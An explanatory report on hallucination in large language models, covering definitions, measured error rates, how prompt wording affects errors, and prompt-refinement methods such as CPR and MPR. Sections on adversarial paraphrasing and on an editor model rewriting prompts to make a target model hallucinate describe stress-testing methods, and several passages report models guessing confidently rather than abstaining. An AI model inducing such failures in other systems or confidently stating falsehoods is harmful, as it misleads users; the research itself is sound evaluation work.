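# Refining prompts before generation to reduce hallucination in large language models, compared with checking answers afterwards

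## What is a hallucination, and when can a system act against it?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Two groups of methods are meant to reduce hallucinations without changing the model. Prompt refinement alters the user's request, called the prompt, before the model answers, by correcting spelling, replacing a wrong term or adding missing context. Post-hoc checking looks for errors in the finished answer by asking the model again, putting verification questions to it or looking up evidence.

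### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 English words make roughly 1,300 tokens (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026, *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every possible next token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

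When chance enters the pick, it is called sampling. A token with probability 0.6 then comes up in about six runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how much room chance gets. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of the token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the system picks the most likely token more often. Raising it to 2 brings the probabilities closer together, at about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Near zero, the system picks the most likely token almost every time. Sharpton and colleagues suggest temperatures up to 0.3 for factual work and 0.7 to 1.0 for brainstorming.

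A model generates each token from the text before it, so one unusual token near the start can change the whole answer. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows OpenAI's GPT-4o giving different answers to the same question. Lowering the temperature makes the output more repeatable, but not necessarily more reliable. If the most likely continuation is false, a system at temperature zero will write the same falsehood every time.

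Nothing in this loop checks the text against the facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know. The paper also contains a proof, for a simplified setting, that the first stage of training produces errors like this even when the training text has no mistakes. The rate of hallucination on a type of fact is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Country capitals occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Later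 stages of training can lower the rate, so the bound applies to a model after the first stage and not to a finished assistant.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. They came to separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. Once people began asking chatbots open questions without supplying a document, the term also came to cover false statements about the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) accordingly distinguishes factuality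 hallucinations, which are wrong about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's input or the supplied text.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows a proposal to treat factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. On that view, judging factuality requires an outside authority, but hallucination can be judged just by comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

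A working definition that covers both traditions is that a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its given source does not support. A statement can meet one of these conditions without the other, as an example from Liu and colleagues illustrates. The prompt includes the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character without a real address, which is true but is an error as an answer from the supplied text. The reverse happens when a document contains a mistake and the model repeats it.

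Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone reporting a hallucination should first state three things: the reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model had access to, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. For a news summary, the reference world is the article, which takes precedence over outside knowledge. For the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference world is the official record, and the model has access to none of it.

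Their definition is narrower than the working one in one respect. If a claim cannot be verified or refuted from the reference world, they label it "unknown" and do not count it as a hallucination. For example, if a model summarizes an article on a company's earnings and adds the chief executive's age, which the article never mentions, the addition is a hallucination by the older summarization standard but not by theirs. Two people using the two standards can therefore score the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

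### How often current models hallucinate

Any rate depends on choices like these, and also on the denominator. One current measurement comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering that the company launched in October 2026. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed the original version to reward a model for holding back when its knowledge runs out. Holding back is called abstention: the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The hallucination rate on this test is

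incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% does not mean that one in nine of its answers is false. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 54. Together, the two figures imply that it got roughly 59% of all questions right and only about 5% wrong.

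The effect of the denominator is clearer in an older pair of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, from September 2025, gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table applies the Artificial Analysis formula to OpenAI's numbers.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
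|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 99% |

By accuracy alone o4-mini is slightly the better model. It is also wrong on three questions out of four.

The numbers change again with a different reference world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial worlds, including grid maps with doors, fire and floods, in which a program has a record of every fact and can mark every answer. On the grid maps, the share of false answers ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.5 to 28.1% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and on 25.3% of those that required working out the effects of an action. It is debatable whether the second figure measures hallucination or just weak reasoning. Liang and colleagues discuss a similar case, a model that answered that 1.11 is bigger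 than 1.9, and conclude that the two are hard to tell apart. A claim that a method "cuts hallucinations by 40%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors its developers counted and what they divided by.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user types "explain how GAM is traind". The missing "e" is harmless, but "GAM" is ambiguous. It may be a typo for GAN, a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks learn by competing. One produces artificial examples, such as pictures, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. But GAM could also stand for generalized additive model, a statistical model that makes predictions by adding up one smooth curve for each input variable. The two have quite different training methods, and the user's intended meaning isn't clear from the prompt.

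**The prompt.** Refinement acts here, before there is an answer. A refiner model, usually a small one, receives the question and perhaps the conversation before it. It cannot know what the target model, which writes the reply, would get wrong, so it can only work on what looks faulty in the prompt. It can safely correct "traind", but with "GAM" it has to guess, leave the term alone or ask. *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shim, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives changing "GAM" to "GAN" as an example of a successful correction. For a statistician asking about generalized additive models (GAMs), the same change would be a failure. Such a change in what the prompt asks is called intent drift, and it can produce an answer that is true in every sentence but doesn't address the user's question.

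Leaving the prompt alone carries a risk too. Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *CPR* that a model given a vague request tends to answer an assumed intention. A good prompt can also prevent some errors in advance. For example, Sharpton and colleagues describe telling the model to work from supplied sources and not to produce its own citations, which prevents the most direct way of inventing references.

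**Retrieval.** Many systems next fetch documents or database rows and give them to the model as evidence. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, retrieval enlarges the part of the world that the model can see. This helps a great deal when the answer is in a document and much less when the model has to infer it. A model can also misread the evidence. In the example, a search for "GAM" may well return pages on generalized additive models, which settles the meaning without anyone having chosen it. A user who meant GAN then gets a well-sourced answer about the wrong subject. A system can also retrieve evidence later, to test a draft answer.

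**Generation.** The target model now writes its answer token by token. It might write, "A GAM is a generalized additive model, in which a generator and a discriminator compete." The name is right, but the description is of a generative adversarial network (GAN). Other families of methods work on the target model directly, by training it further or by changing decoding, the procedure that selects each token.

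A checker has a major advantage over a refiner because it sees the draft as well as the question. It can test a specific claim, such as that a generalized additive model contains a discriminator, against a reference work. The system can also generate the answer several times and compare the results. Sharpton and colleagues note that inconsistent output can indicate either an underspecified task or real uncertainty in the model. These causes are hard to tell apart with a term like "GAM". If one sample describes competing networks and the next describes smooth curves, both may be accurate accounts of different things.

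A checker can also miss errors that a refiner introduces. If the refiner has changed "GAM" to "GAN" and the system passes on only the new wording, the checker receives a correct answer to the wrong question and flags nothing. It can detect the error only if it also receives the user's original words.

**Revision or abstention.** Say the checker does flag the sentence about the discriminator. If the system then shows the answer unchanged, the user reads exactly the same falsehood as before. Detection means establishing that a statement is probably false; mitigation means that the answer which reaches the user contains fewer false statements. Getting from one to the other takes a further step, and that step can go wrong. Deleting a flagged sentence may remove a true one. A rewritten sentence comes out of the same token-by-token process as the first draft and may contain a fresh error. Liang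 and colleagues keep the two operations apart in their survey of models that correct themselves, as "Self-Evaluation" and "Self-Update". (The vocabulary varies here too. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, reserve "mitigation" for the repair of finished output. In the wider sense, a refiner that leads to fewer false statements mitigates as well, without ever detecting one.)

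A system can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues tested this with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones.

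Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p)L$ points from answering. This is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. With no penalty, it should always guess, and Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers more than abstentions.

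If the system abstains, the user gets no explanation of how to train anything. For "GAM", a less drastic option is to ask the user which of the two meanings they intend. The system can do this before it generates any of the answer, provided that some part of it has detected the ambiguity.

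## How much does the way a question is worded affect hallucination?

Prompt refinement can work only if a model that answers a question wrongly would answer a better version of it correctly. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. Rewording a question often changes whether a model answers it correctly, but the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the overall error rate changes little. Errors in a prompt's content, such as a mistyped number or an added false statement, do more harm.

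### Six faults in prompts

| Fault | Example | How it could lead to a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface error | "explain how a GAN is traind" | The misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, and the model misreads it. |
| Wrong or rare term | "GAM" where the user means "GAN" | The model describes the wrong thing, or has seen the term too seldom to know much about it. |
| Ambiguity | "How big is Georgia?" | The model picks the US state when the user means the country. |
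| Missing information | "What is the maximum dose?" | The model assumes a drug that the user never named. |
| False premise | "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" | The model explains the premise instead of correcting it. |
| Request for unsupported detail | "Which brand of oil does the recipe use?", when the recipe just lists "oil" | The model supplies a plausible brand. |

An ill-formed prompt has spelling or grammar errors, wrong terms, ambiguity or missing information. False premises and requests for unsupported detail also occur in well-written prompts, and a refiner that only corrects the language leaves them in. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of faulty prompts, includes similar faults: spelling, grammar and punctuation errors, questions that omit the person or thing they are about, and arguments that rely on an untested assumption.

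### Typing errors

A model usually reads a common word as a single token. A typo can split the word into fragments that rarely occurred in the training text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, misspelled 10% of the words in each prompt, either by replacing one letter with a neighboring one on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The table gives average accuracy over four tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic.

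| Model | Clean prompt | Neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Extended reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 less sensitive to wording and may have made it more sensitive, though the GPT figures come from a subset of 100 examples. Swapped letters lowered accuracy far more than extra length did. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean prompts, 84.0% with added fillers such as "um", and 56.9% with swapped letters.

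The effect of a typo depends heavily on which word it hits. On GSM8K, when the model had answered the clean version correctly, it got the damaged version wrong 77% of the time if the typo hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Some of the measured loss comes from scoring rather than misreading, because a typo that turns 48 into 84 creates a different problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, with typos in either the relevant part of a problem or an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Typos in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points, while those in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, which is within the margin of error.

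*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 12 languages, using typos that imitated real keyboard mistakes and left numbers unchanged. The losses were smaller. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' scores fell from just over 50 to about 45 on a reading test and barely changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The average loss was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma models and 3.7% for the largest.

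Both papers measure accuracy, which counts abstentions, arithmetic mistakes and false statements all as errors. They show that typos cause wrong answers, but not how many of those answers are hallucinations.

In principle, a refiner should correct typos, since accuracy recovered completely when Zhu and colleagues restored the original tokens. Real repairs did much worse because the repairer has to guess the original. An ordinary spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighboring-key typos on yes/no reading questions, but it lowered accuracy further on both tests when letters were swapped, because it sometimes chose a real but incorrect word. When Llama-3.1-8B repaired its own prompts, accuracy on the reading questions fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote the passages that contained the answers. A much larger rewriter, Llama-3.3-70B, recovered all of the lost accuracy in one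 of four conditions and none in the other three. Each test had only 100 examples, so small differences mean little, but the fall to 13% is a large one.

### The same question in other words

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, isolated the effect of phrasing. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question, discarded any that failed two automatic checks of meaning, and had people examine about 1,250 pairs. The annotators agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. They also turned off sampling, so that answers could not change because of random token choices. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of 13 models. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems.

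| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions whose result changed with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, wording changed the result for almost a third of the questions, yet average accuracy fell by less than one point. Better wordings exist for many questions, which is the best argument for refinement. A serious difficulty is that a refiner that rephrases without knowing which wording will work should lose about as many correct answers as it gains.

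Deliberately difficult paraphrases cause more errors. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a question but make another model fail. They used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so the results can show losses but not improvements. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 9.9% of the time when given one paraphrase, and at least one wrong answer 26.0% of the time when given five. For the older reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 38.1% and 50.3%. The results also depend on a judge model, a language model used to score text, to check that each paraphrase kept the meaning. If it missed a change of meaning, a correct answer to the altered question would count as a failure.

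Some apparent sensitivity to wording is chance. In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) separated the effect of wording from chance in two experiments with GPT-3.5 on about 370,000 questions. In one, the model answered the same wording six times at a temperature of 1. In the other, it answered the original and five paraphrases once each.

| | All six answers right | At least one right |
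|---|---|---|
| Same wording, six times | 56.4% | 78.3% |
| Six different wordings | 44.3% | 79.4% |

Even with identical wording, about 22% of the questions received both right and wrong answers. Paraphrasing raised that to 35%, almost entirely by producing wrong answers to questions the model had reliably answered correctly. It barely increased the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once. This fits a finding in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025). Its system learned to choose among rewriting strategies and, on many standard benchmarks, nearly always left the question unchanged.

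### Vague questions and rare words

Paraphrasing keeps a question's meaning fixed, so these experiments provide little evidence about questions whose meaning is unclear. The largest study of unclear questions is observational. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, had a language model label 369,837 questions for features such as vagueness, rare words and nested clauses. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question, and the researchers sorted the questions into safe (no wrong answers), borderline (one to three) and risky (four to six).

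The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of falling into a riskier category are twice as high for questions with the feature.

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specific detail | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
| Contains a presupposition | 1.06 |
| Needs specialist knowledge | 1.00 |
| Has a clear, findable answer | 0.33 |

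Vagueness is the feature of wording most strongly linked to bad outcomes. If 30% of specific questions had a bad outcome, an odds ratio of 2.38 would put the figure for vague ones at about 50%. Rare words hardly matter by comparison, which weakens the case for methods that put effort into replacing unusual terms.

The ratios are correlations, and they come from the version of the analysis that doesn't adjust for dataset or type of task. Vague questions may simply be more common in datasets that supply no passage to answer from, where GPT-4o does worse anyway. The main associations kept their direction when the researchers left out one dataset at a time, so they probably aren't due to a single dataset, but this doesn't show that adding detail would prevent errors. Scoring can also count correct answers as errors. If the reference answer to "How big is Georgia?" gives the area of the country,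 a correct answer about the US state is marked wrong. Some of the risk attached to vague questions could therefore reflect misunderstanding rather than false statements.

The study also gives little support to the common advice to keep prompts short. Longer questions and questions with more clauses were associated with fewer errors (odds ratios of 0.81 and 0.77), perhaps because the extra words supplied useful context, although complex clauses were associated with more errors.

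### False statements in the prompt

A model generates its answer from the text in its prompt, so a false statement there can make a false continuation more likely. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests this with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Some versions of each question add a true statement and others add a false one. Both kinds contain extra text, so comparing them isolates the effect of falsehood. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 points lower with the false statement. GPT-5.2 lost the most, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 1.7 points from a much lower starting accuracy. GPT-5.2's responses averaged about 45 tokens, which left little room to question the statement in writing, so longer answers might have been more accurate.

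The ratio of 1.06 for presuppositions covers presuppositions of every kind, most of which are true, so it need not conflict with this. For example, "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" correctly presupposes that she won two.

A false premise is harder for a refiner to fix than a typo. The refiner must detect that the premise is false, and a small refiner will often have less knowledge of the subject than the model it is meant to help. A refiner that removes premises without checking them could also delete a true condition that the question needs.

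### Rewriting prompts to cause hallucinations

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an editor model to rewrite 500 prompts, each with a source text, to make a target model hallucinate. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100 and gave an explanation, and the editor used both to revise the prompt again. In the main experiment, the small model Mistral-7B was both editor and target. The process ran for up to five rounds, and the researchers kept the prompt with the highest-scoring answer.

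The average score rose from 25 to 82 for additions that the source does not support, and from 29 to 79 for errors of interpretation or reasoning. Keeping the highest of several scores inflates the result somewhat, since a few answers will be bad by chance. Still, the judge was detecting a real problem, since a separate check of individual claims found at least one unsupported claim in 577 of the 1,000 final answers.

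The edits are more informative about wording than the scores are. The editor most often cut source content from the prompt (3,595 times) or deleted instructions to avoid unsupported claims or to abstain (3,043 times). Padding the prompt was a distant third, at 231. These counts measure how often the editor used each edit, not how often it worked. In a further test on 200 rewrites, the editor received no feedback but still cut content in 84% of them and deleted such instructions in 80%, while the hallucination score rose in only 39%. So the editor's use of these two edits is partly habit, and the study does not establish which edit is most effective.

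Neither is really a change of wording, though, since one removes the evidence and the other removes the instruction not to guess. Explicit requests for unsupported detail, such as asking the model to "elaborate on" an event that the source barely mentions, made up only 0.42% of rewrites across all configurations. The study offers little evidence on the effect of such requests, though the mechanism is plausible.

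Many of the edited prompts were also no longer fair questions. An expert examined 50 of them and judged that 43 could still be answered from the source, but that only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. Among 219 prompts that passed a stricter automatic check, 89 answers (41%) contained unsupported claims. Fair prompts can therefore produce hallucinations, but without the same check on answers to the original prompts, it's impossible to say how many of the 89 resulted from the editing.

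Lee and colleagues then gave 200 of the prompts to five models, including the one they had targeted. On each model, between 107 and 114 prompts scored at least 80, but only 20 did so on all five. Because a prompt that makes one model hallucinate often doesn't have that effect on another, a refiner tuned to one model's weaknesses may not suit other models.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

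If wording drives hallucination, it should be possible to spot questions likely to cause it before any model answers them. HalluciBot, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a small classifier that tries to do this using only the question and a tag for the type of task. The researchers trained it on the GPT-3.5 experiment with paraphrases, labeling a question "yes" if at least one of the six answers was wrong.

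On the test set, HalluciBot was right 69.5% of the time, with an F1 score of 76.0%. F1 combines the share of flagged questions that were correctly flagged with the share of bad questions that the system caught. A program that always answered "yes" would reach 59.3% accuracy and an F1 of 74.4% on the same questions. The classifier has learned something, but the F1 score makes it look much better than it is. About 94% of the test questions were multiple choice, unlike most questions people ask a chatbot.

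Predicting hallucination successfully also wouldn't establish that wording causes it. A question about an obscure person's birthday is risky however it is phrased, and a classifier can learn to recognize the topic. Testing the effect of wording requires checking whether rewriting a flagged question helps. The paper reports 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions after guided rewriting, but it counts a question as correct if any one of several answers is right. By that measure, rewriting the flagged questions without further guidance scored 92.9%.

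### What better wording cannot fix

No wording will get a model to recall a fact it never learned. Yu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B up to eight paraphrases of each question from two factual question sets. It answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 38% to 42% of the questions in SimpleQuestions and 24% to 26% of those in PopQA, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. A perfect refiner restricted to those paraphrases could not have done better, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Larger models know more, but the proof by Kalai and colleagues implies that facts which occur only once in the training text remain a source of errors after the first stage of training. For such facts, rewording the question is not enough, and a refiner has to retrieve the answer, or a document containing it, and add it to the prompt.

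Better wording also doesn't change how readily a model guesses. The two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA had nearly the same accuracy, but one gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it hardly ever abstained. In the experiments above, paraphrasing never changed average accuracy by anywhere near that much. A clearer question doesn't remove the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in most popular benchmarks.

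Rewording can even make guessing worse. Faghih and colleagues had seven models write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, in the hope of drawing out knowledge that the original wording missed. Four of the results, in percent of questions before and after:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
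| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

The paper presents this as an improvement because six of the seven models gave more right answers, but the same six also gave more wrong ones. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose by 1.3 points and its rate of false answers rose by 28 points, so an experiment that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement and missed the larger rise in false ones.

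## How do Curative and Multi-stage Prompt Refinement work?

Curative Prompt Refinement (CPR) and its extension, Multi-stage Prompt Refinement (MPR), come from a group at Korea University. Each puts a small language model between the user and the target model. The small model corrects the prompt, then adds a few sentences of background, which the papers call descriptions. These are meant to supply missing information, which rewording alone cannot do, but they can be false because they come from the small model's memory.

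### Training the refiner

Shim and colleagues trained CPR's refiner on three sets of paired examples.

| Source | Pairs | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia text, with punctuation errors that GPT-3.5 inserted | 10,000 | Correcting punctuation |
| MQR: questions before and after editing | 2,114 | Rephrasing unclear questions |
| Wikidata: keywords and short descriptions | 10,000 | Writing descriptions |

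The full MQR dataset has 427,719 question pairs, about 200 times as many as CPR's 2,114. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *How to Ask Better Questions?*, collected them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose members edit one another's questions. In one pair, "Spaghetti carbonara, mixing" becomes "How to mix a spaghetti carbonara?" CPR's pairs probably come from the portion set aside for development (2,112 pairs) or the one for testing (2,113), since the sizes almost exactly match. If so, the examples are good, since annotators judged that 92% of a sample from these portions kept their meaning. But the refiner's training examples would rarely replace one term with another, because these portions included only pairs whose two versions had nearly the same nouns and verbs.

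Rewriting can easily change a question's meaning. Chu and colleagues had people examine 75 rewritten questions. Their best system raised the share of grammatical questions from 41% to 91%, but only 71% of its rewrites kept the original meaning. An ordinary grammar corrector preserved the meaning every time but raised the share of grammatical questions only to 56%. CPR's refiners are newer and much larger models, so they should preserve meaning better.

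Shim and colleagues tested the rewriting with BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which measure how closely two texts match, mainly by counting shared words. Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score of Llama-2, one of the refiners, from 12.8 to 23.1. Such scores are poor at detecting intent drift. For example, "How is a GAN trained?" and "How is a GAM trained?" differ by one letter and share four of their five words.

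MPR uses the same number of MQR pairs but replaces the other two datasets. Its grammar examples come from *CoEdIT* (2023), a collection of text edits made to follow instructions such as "fix the grammar". Most of these edits leave the meaning unchanged, which the CoEdIT paper lists as a limitation, so the data may be of little use for correcting facts. MPR's descriptions rely on *Magpie* (2024), a dataset of requests and responses that were both written by Llama 3, although the MPR paper describes it as pairs of keywords and descriptions. To build it, Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it made up a request, and then had it answer. A refiner trained on these pairs imitates another model's answers, including any false ones.

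The MPR paper also reports BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores. For Llama-2, Phi-2 and Gemma, all nine scores after fine-tuning are identical to those in the CPR paper. The two methods use different training data, and the MPR paper lists the third model as Gemma-2, a later version. Nine exact matches are very unlikely under those conditions, so the scores were probably carried over from the CPR experiment.

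Both methods use small models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned CPR's on a single graphics card with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and learns a correction, the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an example rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, and together they contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. Leaving $W$ unchanged also makes the model less likely to lose what it learned before, which matters for CPR because the refiner has to write its descriptions from that knowledge.

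### From a faulty prompt to a longer one

CPR corrects and rephrases the prompt in one step. The refiner then generates several descriptions, ranks them, and attaches the best ones to the corrected prompt. The target model answers the combined text. Because the refiner changes only the prompt, it works with any target model, including one the user can reach only through a company's website.

MPR divides the correction into stages. A classifier estimates which stage of error the prompt has reached, and fine-tuned small models repair punctuation, typing mistakes and misused key terms. MPR then generates descriptions over several rounds, reviewing its own output, and ranks them. This is how "explain how GAM is traind" might change along the way:

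| Step | Prompt |
|---|---|
| User's text | explain how GAM is traind |
| Punctuation | Explain how GAM is traind. |
| Typing mistakes | Explain how GAM is trained. |
| Key terms | Explain how a GAN is trained. |
| Description | Explain how a GAN is trained. A GAN consists of a generator and a discriminator, which learn by competing. |

Replacing "GAM" with "GAN" helps a student who mistyped "GAN" but changes the question for a statistician who meant a generalized additive model. MPR's training data offers little help in telling the two cases apart, since neither MQR nor CoEdIT appears to contain many replaced terms. The refiner must rely on its earlier training, and the general text used to train a small model probably contains "GAN" more often than "GAM". The MPR paper notes a related weakness, that the method may do worse in fields with specialized jargon, such as law and medicine.

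Once the prompt contains "GAN", the refiner writes every description about GANs, so ranking the descriptions cannot recover the original meaning. Tests in which researchers insert errors into prompts are also unlikely to reveal the problem, because the odd term in those prompts really is a mistake and restoring the usual one is correct, whereas a real user may have meant the odd term.

### Ranking descriptions by perplexity

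To choose among the descriptions, CPR uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens, the standard formula, given for example in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(w_j \mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\right)$$

Here $p(w_j \mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$ based on all the tokens before it. The CPR paper writes $p(w_j \mid w_{j-1})$, which uses only the previous token. This is probably shorthand, since language models normally use the whole preceding text.

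A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Suppose the refiner has kept the term "GAM" and generates two four-token descriptions, counting each word as one token. The probabilities are invented for the example.

| Description | Token probabilities | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMs are neural networks | 0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.036 | 2.30 |
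| GAMs add smooth curves | 0.4, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0004 | 7.07 |

For the first description, the natural logarithms of the probabilities are −0.916, −0.693, −1.609 and −0.105. They add up to −3.324. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 0.831, and $e^{0.831}$ is about 2.30.

The first description is false and the second is true, but the first ranks higher because it has lower perplexity. "Neural networks" is a very common phrase, so "networks" is almost certain to follow "neural". "Add smooth curves" describes the model correctly but is a less common way to continue a sentence.

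CPR's refiner generates descriptions one at a time and stops as soon as one exceeds a perplexity threshold. It then sorts the descriptions it has kept and passes on the best few. The paper gives the threshold as 15 where it describes the method, but as 5 where it describes the test of the descriptions, which allowed up to five per query. At 15, the refiner in the example keeps both descriptions and puts the false one first. At 5, it discards the true one and stops generating.

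An error can also disappear in the average. Take a description of 50 tokens with a perplexity of 3, and change one token to a wrong year that the model considers unlikely, with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.33. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises only to about 3.2. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a related result for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type copies one endlessly long string with complete certainty, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. (Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, so zero means no uncertainty at all.)

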